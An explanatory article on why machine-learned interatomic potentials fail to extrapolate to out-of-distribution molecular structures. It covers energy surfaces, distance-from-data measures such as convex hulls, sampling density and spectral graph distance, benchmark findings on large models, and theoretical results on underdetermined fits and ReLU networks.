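# How machine-learned models fail to extrapolate to out-of-distribution inputs, with molecular energy surfaces as a test case

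## What is a molecular energy surface, and how does a model learn one?

A machine-learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters so that the function reproduces a collection of examples, each an input with its correct output. The model can then predict outputs for new inputs. Its predictions are usually good when a new input resembles the examples. The model has to extrapolate when an input lies in a region that the training data cover poorly or not at all. Its errors there can be many times larger, and the output often gives no sign of them.

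Extrapolation is hard to study in most applications because new correct answers are slow to collect or depend on human judgement. It is easier to study with the energy of a molecule, which quantum mechanics determines from the positions of the atoms. A computer can calculate this energy for almost any arrangement of atoms, but the calculation takes a lot of computing time. Over the past two decades, chemists and physicists have trained many models to predict the energy with far less computation. Researchers call these models machine-learned interatomic potentials or machine-learned force fields. We use "learned potential" for both.

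### The surface, the forces and the motion of atoms

Take two lithium atoms. In the molecule Li₂ they sit 2.67 ångströms apart (one ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and pulling them apart costs 1.06 electronvolts (eV). A plot of energy against distance shows a steep wall where the atoms are too close, a minimum at 2.67 Å, and a slope that flattens to a constant as they separate. A common textbook approximation is the Morse potential,

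V(r) = D [1 − exp(−a(r − r₀))]²

where r₀ is the distance at the minimum, D the energy needed to separate the atoms, and a sets the width of the well. With its three constants in hand, the formula gives a sensible energy even at 10 Å, because the shape of a bond is already in it. A general-purpose learned function has no such shape to start from.

For N atoms the curve becomes a potential energy surface, which gives the energy as a function of all the atomic positions. Such a function exists because electrons are thousands of times lighter than nuclei and adjust almost at once when the nuclei move (the Born–Oppenheimer approximation). Moving or rotating the whole molecule doesn't change its energy, so the surface has 3N − 6 independent coordinates (Käser, Vazquez-Salazar et al., 2022, *Neural Network Potentials for Chemistry*). Ethanol, with nine atoms, has 21 of these coordinates, and aspirin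 has 57. A grid with ten values per coordinate would need 10²¹ calculations for ethanol, so every real training set samples the surface sparsely. Chemists picture the surface as a landscape in which valleys are stable molecules and a reaction crosses a pass from one valley to another.

The force on an atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ, usually given in eV/Å. Molecular dynamics simulates motion by computing the force on every atom, obtaining the accelerations from Newton's second law, advancing the atoms by a time step of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) or less, and repeating. Because each step starts from the result of the previous one, an error in a predicted force affects later positions, and the atoms can reach arrangements unlike those in the learned potential's training data.

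### Reference calculations

The labels for training and testing come from reference calculations, which solve the quantum-mechanical equations for the electrons numerically and approximately. Chemists widely regard a method called CCSD(T) as the gold standard, but its computing time grows roughly as the seventh power of the number of atoms, according to *Machine Learning Force Fields* (Unke, Chmiela and colleagues, 2020), so doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the time by about 128. Density functional theory (DFT) is much faster. It works with the electron density and approximates one term, the exchange–correlation functional, whose exact form nobody knows. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (Husistein and Reiher, 2026) reports that more than 90% of all quantum chemistry calculations use DFT. DFT also supplies the labels for most learned potentials.

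Even the faster methods are too slow for long simulations. Unke and colleagues describe a study of what acetaldehyde does after absorbing light, which ran 12,000 trajectories totaling one microsecond. At 0.1 femtoseconds per step, that requires ten billion evaluations of the energy surface. The learned potential used in the study needed fewer than 500,000 reference calculations.

For ethanol, with one common DFT functional, computing the energy and all the forces takes only about 1.5 times as long as computing the energy alone, but it yields 27 force components as well as the energy. These components give the model the slope of the surface at each training point, in addition to its height.

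### Training and measuring error

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between predictions and labels. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, give the usual form for one structure:

L = a (E − Ê)² + b Σᵢ |Fᵢ − F̂ᵢ|²

Here E and Fᵢ are the reference energy and forces, Ê and F̂ᵢ are the predictions, and a and b are weights that the developer picks. A neural network starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss. The loss covers only structures in the training set, so the model's predictions for other structures are a by-product of the fit.

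Most learned potentials predict only the energy and differentiate it to obtain the forces, which guarantees that a simulated molecule cannot gain energy by going round a closed path. Others predict the forces directly, which saves time, but Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* that direct prediction can destabilise molecular dynamics.

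Two averages summarise the remaining error over n predictions. The mean absolute error (MAE) is (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)². Papers give energy errors in meV per atom or in kcal/mol (1 kcal/mol is about 43 meV) and force errors in eV/Å or meV/Å. The RMSE squares each error, so it responds more to large ones. Suppose a model is off by 0.01 eV/Å on 999 force components and by 10 eV/Å on one. The MAE is 0.02 eV/Å, which looks excellent, and the RMSE is 0.32 eV/Å. A reader couldn't tell from either number that a single prediction was absurd. Creed and colleagues raise the same problem with real test sets, where structures near equilibrium dominate and the average can hide severe failures in rare but important configurations.

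### Locality and symmetry

A molecule can have any number of atoms, while a standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello got round this in 2007 by writing the total energy as a sum of atomic energies,

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N

in which each Eᵢ depends only on the atoms within a cutoff distance of atom i, often 5 or 6 Å. An atom together with its neighbours inside the cutoff forms a local environment. The physical excuse is what physicists call the nearsightedness of electronic matter: a distant disturbance usually has little effect on the electrons nearby. The practical gain is large. Cost grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, and a model trained on small molecules can run on big ones, provided that the big ones consist of familiar environments.

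The assumption can fail badly for cumulenes, which are rigid chains of carbon atoms joined by double bonds, with two hydrogen atoms at each end. Twisting one end against the other raises the energy sharply even when the ends are several ångströms apart, because the twist breaks up electron orbitals that run along the whole chain. Unke and colleagues trained several learned potentials on 4,500 structures and compared their predictions for this rotation. The predictions worsened as the chain grew, and for the longest one, with nine carbons, every model failed to reproduce how the energy depends on the angle. One of these models had no cutoff, but it encoded the molecule as inverse distances between atoms, which barely change when the far ends rotate.

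Symmetry is a safer assumption. The energy is invariant, meaning it stays the same when the molecule moves or rotates, or when two identical atoms swap places. Forces are equivariant, meaning they rotate with the molecule. For a rotation A, an equivariant function f satisfies f(Ax) = A f(x). If a model has this property built in, it doesn't have to extrapolate to rotated copies of its training molecules. Some recent models learn the symmetry from data instead, and Creed and colleagues treat the choice between the two approaches as an open debate.

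### The main kinds of learned potential

Kernel methods predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how alike two inputs are; the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ|x − x′|²) equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. The prediction is a weighted sum over the M training examples, f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ K(x, xⱼ), with the weights αⱼ found by solving a set of linear equations. In the Gaussian approximation potential, which *Machine-Learned Potentials for Solvation Modeling* (2025) describes, the inputs are local environments and the output is an atomic energy. A common kernel for such environments, SOAP, blurs the neighbours of each atom into a smooth density and measures how far two densities overlap over all rotations, as *Machine Learning Unifies the Modelling of Materials and Molecules* (2017) explains. Kernel methods do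 well with little data but become slow with large datasets, since the standard solution takes time proportional to M³.

How the input is encoded matters as much as the kernel. Unke and colleagues fitted the energy curve of a two-atom molecule twice, using five points and a Gaussian kernel each time. With the distance r as input, the fitted curve oscillated between the points, had false minima and was qualitatively wrong at large r. With exp(−r) as input, it kept the right shape even beyond the range of the data.

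A second family starts from descriptors, lists of numbers that encode a local environment and do not change when the molecule rotates. One simple entry is Gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−η(rᵢⱼ − μ)²) f(rᵢⱼ), a smooth count of the neighbours at a distance of about μ from atom i; the factor f falls to zero at the cutoff. Other entries record angles. A neural network then converts the list into an atomic energy, or a linear fit adds up the entries with learned weights. Poor descriptors limit the accuracy of any fit built on them. Käser and colleagues cite a comparison on QM9, a database of small organic molecules, in which the test error was 7.40 kcal/mol with 35 standard descriptors and 1.83 with 32 that weighted neighbours by element. With rich enough descriptors, the neural network is optional. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, point to several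 systems where linear or mildly non-linear fits were accurate enough.

Message-passing networks learn the encoding as well. They treat the molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and an edge between any two atoms closer than the cutoff. Each atom starts with a feature vector that represents its element. In every round, the network sums the messages from each atom's neighbours and uses the result to update that atom's vector. After the last round, a readout function converts the vectors into atomic energies. After two rounds an atom's vector also carries information from its neighbours' neighbours, so L rounds extend the reach to at most L times the cutoff. MACE (Batatia, Kovács and colleagues, 2022), a widely used design, uses two rounds with a 5 Å cutoff and so reaches up to 10 Å. The most accurate foundation models, pretrained on large and chemically varied datasets, are graph networks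 of this general type.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues show that one mathematical expansion can represent most of these model families, exactly or as a limit. They believe that training data ultimately determine the quality of any such model.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

A test input is in-distribution when it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution when it comes from a different one. If only the inputs change while the function that links them to the outputs stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift. A learned potential trained on ethanol at room temperature and tested on hot ethanol is a clear example. The hot molecules stretch and bend further, but the energy surface is the same at both temperatures. Thiemann, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) state in *Introduction to machine learning potentials for atomistic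 simulations* that predictions are reliable only if the training data contain sufficiently similar configurations. Judging similarity requires a measure of distance between configurations, and several exist.

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan classify distribution shifts for learned potentials by whether the change is in the composition or size of the molecule, the magnitude of the forces, or the pattern of connections in the graph. For a fixed set of elements, larger forces mean the atoms are in different positions, so a shift in the forces is also a shift in the inputs. But for a strictly local model, the right answer can differ even when the inputs are the same. Two atoms can have identical surroundings inside the cutoff and different ones outside it, as at the ends of a short and a long cumulene, and more data of the same kind can't fix the resulting error.

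Energy surfaces are well suited to studying extrapolation. An experimenter can pick any geometry, however unusual, and compute its label. The labels are practically free of noise, and the surface is usually smooth. Unke and colleagues point out that under these conditions enough samples would in principle allow an error-free reconstruction by interpolation, so label noise is unlikely to explain a large error. Theory also fixes the behaviour at the extremes. Two nuclei pushed together repel each other with an energy that grows as 1/r. At long range the interaction decays as 1/r between charges, as 1/r³ between dipoles and as 1/r⁶ for dispersion, the weak attraction between all atoms. We can therefore tell without a new calculation that a model is wrong if it lets two atoms merge with no rise in energy. The short-range repulsion is steep enough to be difficult for kernel fits, so *A Gaussian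 Approximation Potential for Amorphous Si:H* (2021) supplies it as a fixed formula for each pair of atoms.

Molecular energy surfaces also have limits as a test case. They are not smooth everywhere. In the cumulenes, the energy has a sharp cusp at the top of the rotation barrier, where the electrons switch from one state to another, and all the models rounded it off. DFT is an approximation, and Husistein and Reiher stress that there is no systematic way to improve it. Different functionals give different surfaces. The Universal Model for Atoms, a foundation model trained on half a billion structures, combines five datasets computed with different functionals, and Creed and colleagues find mixed settings and lenient convergence criteria in widely used materials data. When training and test labels come from different settings, the function changes along with the inputs, so part of the measured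 error is not due to extrapolation. A fair test has to recompute the labels with consistent settings.

A model that matches its reference calculations can still disagree with experiment. In a study of methane reacting with MgO⁺ that Unke and colleagues discuss, the simulated reaction rates differed from the measured ones. The researchers traced the difference to the reference calculations, which were unreliable at the transition state, the highest point on the lowest-energy path from reactants to products.

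## How is distance from the training data measured?

A list of numbers can represent a molecule, or the local environment of one atom, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The training data are points in the same space. Whether a model extrapolates depends on where a new point lies relative to them. Researchers measure this in several ways, which often give conflicting results.

### The convex hull

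The classical definition is geometric. A learned potential fitted to Li₂ at distances from 2 to 4 Å interpolates at 3 Å and extrapolates at 5 Å. The convex hull extends this idea to more dimensions. In a plane it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. In general, a new point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_M if there are weights λ₁, …, λ_M such that

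x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_M x_M, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_M = 1.

If no such weights exist, the model extrapolates in the strict sense. The conditions on the weights are linear equations and inequalities, so a standard method called linear programming can either find suitable weights or show that there are none. This avoids constructing the hull, which takes far too long in many dimensions.

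Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this definition is of little use for modern data. In more than about 100 dimensions, they claim, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. They rely partly on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. For N training points and one new point drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions, the chance that the new point lies in the hull tends to zero as d grows, provided N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100 this threshold is about 10¹³ points. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the inner ball with 90% of the radius holds only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003%. A typical new point therefore sits near the surface, with hardly any training points further out to enclose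 it.

Real data behaved the same way. Balestriero and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through a trained image network that encodes each picture as 512 numbers, and kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 of them, 90% of the test pictures lay in the hull of a million training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30.

Even when data have only a few independent ways to vary, a new point can fall outside the convex hull of the training data. For example, a single number, the angle, fixes a position on a circle, yet no point on the circle lies in the convex hull of other points on it. If a million training points are spread around the circle, a new point will be very close to one of them and still count as extrapolation. In simulations with a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of training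 points needed for new points to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. Similarly, ethanol has only 21 independent coordinates, but a descriptor maps them onto a curved surface in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the convex hull of the training data had been computed in the wrong space. He took the activity of a network's last hidden layer and compressed it with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce data to a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them. Most test points lay inside the hull in this compressed space, but other measures of proximity to the training data were more closely related to accuracy. The two sides disagree about whether networks interpolate, but neither finds the hull a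 good guide to how well they predict.

### Atomic environments outside the hull

This might not have applied to learned potentials, because descriptors are already unchanged by rotations and swaps of identical atoms, and simulations visit only physically plausible arrangements, so the data can vary in fewer ways than images. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) tested this on three datasets in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*. One has 1,000 configurations of liquid water for training, with 192,000 local environments, and 54 phases of ice for testing. Another covers six elements (lithium, molybdenum, germanium, silicon, nickel and copper) as crystals, strained crystals, surfaces and hot or defective solids, with a random tenth of the structures held back. The third ought to be the easiest, because it contains simulations of a flat cluster of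 13 gold atoms, at five temperatures between 50 and 400 K, in which the cluster never rearranged.

Zeni and colleagues encoded the environments with three common descriptors and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first P components, which gives a P-dimensional version of the data, and ran the linear-programming test for increasing P. With two components, every test environment lay inside the hull. By about 10 to 20 components, almost none did, whatever the material or descriptor, even for the gold cluster. A noticeable share of the copper, nickel, germanium and silicon environments stayed inside, but those were identical to ones in the training set.

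Tsitsvero, Jin and Lyalin (2022), in *Learning Inducing Points and Uncertainty on Molecular Data*, found a similar result with small molecules. They simulated three isomers of C₃H₈O, molecules with the same 12 atoms joined differently, for 100 picoseconds at 300 K. They randomly picked 200 of each isomer's 10,000 snapshots for testing. As they included more of the 720 descriptor entries, the share of test snapshots inside the hull shrank to a small fraction, even though a test snapshot usually had training snapshots about 10 femtoseconds before and after it, which looks like interpolation.

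The test points do lie inside the hull when only the few leading components are counted, so Zeni and colleagues tested whether an accurate model relies only on those. They used the six elements and the gold cluster with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, and recorded the error as they let more components contribute to the predicted energy. The model reached its best accuracy only with so many components that most test environments were outside the hull. It is therefore normal for such models to predict accurately outside the hull.

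This undermines a common explanation. When a learned potential works on new structures, researchers often attribute the success to training data that "cover" them, and offer as evidence a two-dimensional map in which the new points fall among the old ones. Such a map cannot show hull membership. Balestriero and colleagues demonstrated this with the corners of an eight-dimensional cube. Every corner lies outside the hull of the others, but all eight of the popular mapping methods they tried lost that information. These maps may still be useful for other purposes. For instance, *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and Its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (Wong and Yang, 2026) relates unphysical behaviour in simulations to position in principal-component space.

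### Sampling density

Zeni and colleagues proposed a different criterion: a prediction should be reliable where the training set has many points nearby. To estimate how many, they place the test point x* among the training points, find its k* nearest neighbours and compute

ρ(x*) = (k* − 1) / (M V*)

where M is the number of training points and V* is the volume of the sphere that holds those neighbours. The algorithm chooses k* separately for each test point so as to make the estimate as accurate as possible. The volume also requires a number of dimensions. The full length of the descriptor would be misleading, because the data fill only a thin part of that space, so the researchers use the intrinsic dimension d, estimated from the distances between neighbouring training points.

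Suppose M = 1,000, k* = 11 and d = 2. If the 11 neighbours lie within a radius of 0.1, the volume (here an area) is 0.031 and the density is 10/(1,000 × 0.031), or about 0.32. If they lie within a radius of 1, the density is 0.0032, a hundred times lower. With d = 10, increasing the radius tenfold would lower the density by a factor of ten billion, so researchers work with its logarithm.

Zeni and colleagues tested whether density predicts error by training ridge-regression potentials on the six elements and on the gold cluster. For gold they trained on one temperature and tested on the other four. In every dataset, the average force error rose as the sampling density fell. The density also agreed well with the spread of predictions in a committee of models trained on different parts of the data.

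Thin sampling partly predicts failure, but a position outside the hull does not. The relationship is between averages, because the researchers sorted the test environments into bins by density and left out the extremes of the range. A single environment in a sparse region may therefore still get a good prediction. The relation between density and error also differed between systems and models, so there is no universal density below which predictions fail. Zeni and colleagues used linear potentials with fixed descriptors and left networks that learn their own descriptors to future work.

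A more basic limitation is that the density depends only on where the training inputs are, not on the shape of the energy surface. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* that a smooth surface needs fewer data points than a rough one for the same accuracy. Ten nearby examples may be plenty at the bottom of a broad valley but far too few where the energy rises steeply as two atoms collide.

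Other density estimates share this limitation but differ in cost and flexibility. The simplest relative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the training data in units of the data's own spread:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

where m is the mean of the training points and C their covariance matrix. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.2 in another, a point one unit from the centre is at distance 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. The calculation is cheap, but it treats the cloud as a single ellipsoid. For training points on a circle it gives the empty centre a distance of zero. A Gaussian mixture model handles such cases better by combining several ellipsoids. Grasselli and colleagues describe a study that fitted one to the internal features of a neural-network potential and found higher uncertainty where the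 mixture assigned a low probability.

Kernel density estimation puts a small Gaussian bump on every training point and estimates the density at a new point by summing the bumps there. *Foundation interatomic potentials capture structural disorder in metallic glasses* (2026), a study of metals frozen without crystalline order, uses this method to compare its target structures with the 39,720 structures used to fine-tune a MACE model. It counts a structure as out-of-distribution if its density is below the first percentile of the training structures' densities. In the resulting map, the targets lie inside the dense part of the cloud of training points or at its edge.

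### The choice of representation

All of these measures depend on the representation. Zeni and colleagues found that the density values changed when they switched descriptors. Choosing a representation is harder with neural networks because each network learns its own features. According to *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026), attempts to reconstruct one universal potential's features from another's leave substantial errors. The same structure may therefore be close to the training data for one model and far from it for another. Even the features of a closely related model can be an imperfect substitute. The metallic-glass study computed its densities with the starting weights of the MACE model, so its map leaves out whatever the model learned during fine-tuning.

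Researchers must also decide whether to compare individual atomic environments or whole structures. A model may extrapolate only at a defect, an interface or a reacting bond, while the surrounding material closely resembles the training data. If one atom in a 1,000-atom structure has an environment unlike those in the training data, averaging the descriptors over all atoms nearly hides the difference. Measures for individual atoms, such as the extrapolation grades used to monitor simulations, avoid this problem.

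### Three kinds of shift

A density is a single number, so it doesn't show what makes a structure unusual. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan's classification is more informative because it treats three kinds of shift as separate axes.

A shift in atomic features is a change in the elements, their proportions or the number of atoms. Examples include going from carbon dioxide, with three atoms, to a system of 91 atoms, and from mixed organic molecules to pure carbon. A shift in force norm is a change in the length of the force vectors. It occurs when a model trained on structures near equilibrium is applied to a hydrogen molecule with its two atoms pushed close together, and it can also occur with transition states and high-temperature simulations. A shift in connectivity is a change in which atoms are neighbours in the model's graph. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan illustrate it with P₄S₆, which is tetrahedral,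 whereas the training molecules are typically flat.

A structure can be unusual on one axis and ordinary on the others. The researchers found a similar distribution of connectivities at different force norms among new molecules from SPICEv2, an extended collection of mostly organic molecules.

A user can check all three without a new reference calculation. Changes in composition or size are visible from the chemical formula. For the force norm, a fast approximate force field is often enough. On aspirin, the force norms from such a model correlated strongly with the DFT values, even though its absolute errors were large. Connectivity is harder to compare, because two graphs may have different numbers of atoms and no natural way to match them up.

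### The spectral distance between graphs

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan compare graphs through the eigenvalues of a matrix. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two atoms are within the cutoff and a 0 elsewhere. The degree of an atom is its number of neighbours, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. The normalised graph Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, and they stay the same when someone numbers the atoms differently. The number of zeros among them equals the number of separate pieces in the graph.

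Take three atoms in a straight row, 3 Å apart, and a cutoff of 5 Å. The middle atom has two neighbours. The end atoms are 6 Å from each other, so each has only one. The Laplacian is

| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | 1 | −1/√2 | 0 |
| Atom 2 | −1/√2 | 1 | −1/√2 |
| Atom 3 | 0 | −1/√2 | 1 |

and its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2. Now bend the row until the ends are less than 5 Å apart. Every atom has two neighbours, all the off-diagonal entries become −1/2, and the eigenvalues are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The squared spectral distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two sorted lists:

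(0 − 0)² + (1 − 1.5)² + (2 − 1.5)² = 0.5

When two graphs differ in size, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan pad the shorter list of eigenvalues with zeros. They compare each test molecule with the average spectrum of the training set, because comparing it with every training graph would take too long. The average loses detail, but the resulting distance correlated strongly with the number of training graphs close to the test graph. That number is a crude measure of sampling density, so the two approaches are more closely related than they appear.

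The example also shows some weaknesses of this distance. It jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the end atoms come within 5 Å of each other, although the molecule has hardly changed. Once all three atoms are neighbours, further bending has no effect on it. The spectrum doesn't depend on the elements either, so water and carbon dioxide have identical spectra at this cutoff. Because of the padding, the distance also depends on the size of the molecules. Two molecules of 10 and 20 atoms, each with every atom connected to every other, are about 11 apart, far more than the row and the triangle. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan reduce this effect in their connectivity test by first removing molecules of unusual size or composition.

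A simpler quantity is the coordination number, the number of near neighbours an atom has. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Density diversity in training data governs thermodynamic transferability* as a physical measure of which conditions a training set covers, from gas to dense liquid. In their systems, changing the mass density altered the pattern of neighbours more than changing the temperature did.

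### Large models beyond one standard deviation

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan used the three axes to examine four of the largest openly available learned potentials of early 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Training structures | Test data | Shifts examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-OFF | 4.7 million | 951,000, mostly organic molecules | 10,000 new molecules from SPICEv2 | all three |
| MACE-MP | 15 million | 1.5 million inorganic materials | its own training data | force norm |
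| EquiformerV2 | 150 million | over 100 million catalyst structures | catalyst systems unlike those in training | force norm |
| JMP | 240 million | over 100 million molecules and catalyst structures | test set of small organic molecules | all three |

In one study, a structure counted as out-of-distribution if its force norm, size or connectivity was more than one standard deviation from the training mean. The mean absolute force error on such structures was 2 to 10 times larger than on the rest, with MACE-OFF at the upper end of this range. For materials and catalysts, the study used only force norms, because tightly packed atoms give nearly uniform graphs.

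Absolute errors can be larger when forces are larger, so part of the increase at high force norms may simply reflect the size of the labels. But scale alone cannot explain why the errors of MACE-OFF and GemNet-T, a network that the researchers trained on the same data, also rose on molecules whose forces were smaller than usual. Both models were also worse on molecules that were smaller or larger than the training molecules. If the training set has few small molecules with small forces, training does little to make the model fit them well.

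MACE-MP had no clear held-out test set, so Kreiman and Krishnapriyan evaluated it on structures from its training data. Its errors still grew for structures with unusual force norms. Since these structures were not new to the model, novelty cannot explain the errors, but thin sampling could, because rare structures contribute little to the training loss. The researchers expect that accuracy would have fallen more steeply on a held-out test set.

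One standard deviation is a low threshold for calling a structure out-of-distribution. If a quantity follows a bell curve, about 32% of the training data lie beyond it. With three such independent quantities, about 68% of the training structures would be out-of-distribution on at least one. The metallic-glass study, by contrast, set its threshold so that only 1% of its training structures fell outside. The factor of 2 to 10 therefore applies to moderately unusual molecules, and the error on very unusual ones could be larger.

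The journal version of the study, *Understanding and mitigating distribution shifts for universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (Kreiman and Krishnapriyan, 2025), drops the MACE-MP test and covers seven models. The added models include versions of MACE, EquiformerV2 and a newer design called eSEN, each trained on more than 100 million structures. JMP and eSEN had lower absolute errors than MACE-OFF, which was trained on far less data, but errors still grew by a factor of 2 to 10 under the same threshold. eSEN was also much less accurate for molecules with high charge or spin, which none of the three axes measures.

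## Why does a fitted model go wrong far from its data?

Errors grow, on average, where training points are sparse, but the density of points doesn't indicate what a model will predict there. The training data leave the fit underdetermined, because many functions match the same examples equally well but differ elsewhere. The function that training produces depends on the model's inductive bias, a tendency towards some functions over others that comes from its architecture, loss and training method. Far from the data, this bias mostly determines the prediction.

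### Many surfaces fit the same data

Suppose a learned potential V̂(r) for a two-atom molecule matches the reference energy and force at the distances r₁, …, r_M. For any number c, the function

V̂(r) + c (r − r₁)² (r − r₂)² … (r − r_M)²

matches them too. The added term is zero at every training point, and because each factor is squared, its slope is zero there as well. Everywhere else it can be as large as we like. More training points rule out some of these functions but always leave infinitely many.

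A message-passing network can also fit its training graphs perfectly and still be wrong on other graphs. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) describes a theorem by Yehudai and colleagues that shows this. In t rounds, a node collects information from a tree of its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. Suppose every test graph contains at least one node whose tree never occurs in the training graphs. Then for any task that a network with t rounds can solve, there is a network with at most t + 3 rounds that solves it perfectly on the training graphs and has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. The proof uses the fact that a large enough network can assign any value to any tree. So if each test molecule contains even one unfamiliar local environment, a perfect fit to the training molecules does not guarantee any accuracy on the test molecules.

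Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, apply this reasoning to molecular dynamics. For a crystal in which every atom vibrates in its own parabolic well, about the simplest possible energy surface, they construct a smooth potential that reproduces every training energy and force exactly. Its average error on new structures from the true distribution is also tiny, and shrinks exponentially as the number of coordinates grows. But the potential has a small basin around each training structure, and a simulation started from one of these structures stays close to it for an exponentially long time. In many dimensions, the basins together contain almost none of the probability, so a random test set almost never includes a structure inside one. In a numerical illustration of this kind of trapping, the atoms vibrated at 12.5 terahertz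 instead of the correct 6.25.

Their other construction gives wrong results no matter how long the simulation runs. It adds a broad energy well just outside the region that the training data cover. The well's depth per atom is only a few times the thermal energy kT, but in many dimensions the volume there is so large that nearly all the probability moves into the well. Building locality and symmetry into the model doesn't always prevent this.

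Ananth and Yue also prove that if the error in the total energy is at most δ for every possible structure, the probabilities of any set of structures under the learned and the true surface differ by at most 1 − exp(−2δ/kT). At 300 K, where kT is about 0.026 eV, an error of 1 meV gives a difference of at most about 7%. But an error of 1 meV per atom in a system of 1,000 atoms gives a δ of 1 eV, for which the bound is almost 100%. Matching energies and forces on a sample of structures also doesn't limit the error on the rest.

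Ananth and Yue point out that these worst-case results do not imply that any particular learned potential fails, and they leave open how often such failures occur in practice. Training is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others, so the risk of failure depends on which ones it tends to produce.

### A single bond as an example

In a simple example, a bond's true energy is a Morse potential with its minimum at r₀ = 1.0 Å, a separation energy D of 4.5 eV and a width constant a of 2 per Å. The training data cover distances from 0.9 to 1.2 Å. The energy is 0.22 eV at the short end and 0.49 eV at the long end, so a simulation at 300 K would rarely leave this range. A flexible model with enough data can fit the curve in that range almost perfectly.

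The energy curve has a different shape outside the training range. At 0.5 Å the energy is 13.3 eV and the slope is −84 eV/Å, so the atoms repel each other strongly. At 3.0 Å the energy is 4.3 eV, close to the 4.5 eV of two separate atoms, and the slope is only 0.3 eV/Å. A general-purpose function can fit the training energies without reproducing either the steep repulsion or the flattening.

### Continuation in a straight line

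A neural network alternates linear steps with a simple non-linear function, the activation function. The ReLU, max(0, x), is a common choice. With one distance as input and one hidden layer, a ReLU network computes

f(r) = c + w₁ max(0, u₁r + b₁) + w₂ max(0, u₂r + b₂) + …

Each term is flat on one side of the point where uⱼr + bⱼ = 0 and sloped on the other, so the sum is a series of connected straight pieces. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) illustrates this with a double-well potential. Training adjusts the slopes of the pieces and the points where they meet until the sum follows the curve. Beyond the last of these points, the final piece continues in a straight line forever.

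Any finite ReLU network must therefore become linear eventually, but its last hinge could lie a long way out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how fast it happens after training. Their theorem concerns a ReLU network f with two layers, trained with squared loss in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. The network is infinitely wide and starts from random weights with a certain scaling, and gradient descent trains it in infinitely small steps. Under these conditions training is equivalent to kernel regression with a particular fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Take any direction v from the origin and go out to the point tv. As t grows,

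f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β h for any h > 0,

where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The average slope over the step h comes within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε, so the deviation from a straight line shrinks like 1/t.

The rate can be explained intuitively by where the hinges lie, which hardly changes during training in this regime. Along a given direction, a hidden unit's hinge lies where its weight times t cancels its bias. If weights and biases are drawn at random from the same bell curve, the share of units with a hinge beyond t is arctan(1/t)/π. That is 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100, so fewer and fewer hinges remain that could bend the function.

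Real networks have finite width and often more layers, so Xu and colleagues checked the prediction by experiment. They trained networks with two or four layers on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to its predictions along each, from the edge of the training data to ten times the data's range beyond it. In more than 96% of cases the line's R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was above 0.99. A true parabola over the same stretch would have an R² of about 0.96, so the networks' predictions were much straighter than their quadratic targets, though an R² above 0.99 still allows some bending near the edge. The networks failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings they did extrapolate the sum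 of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

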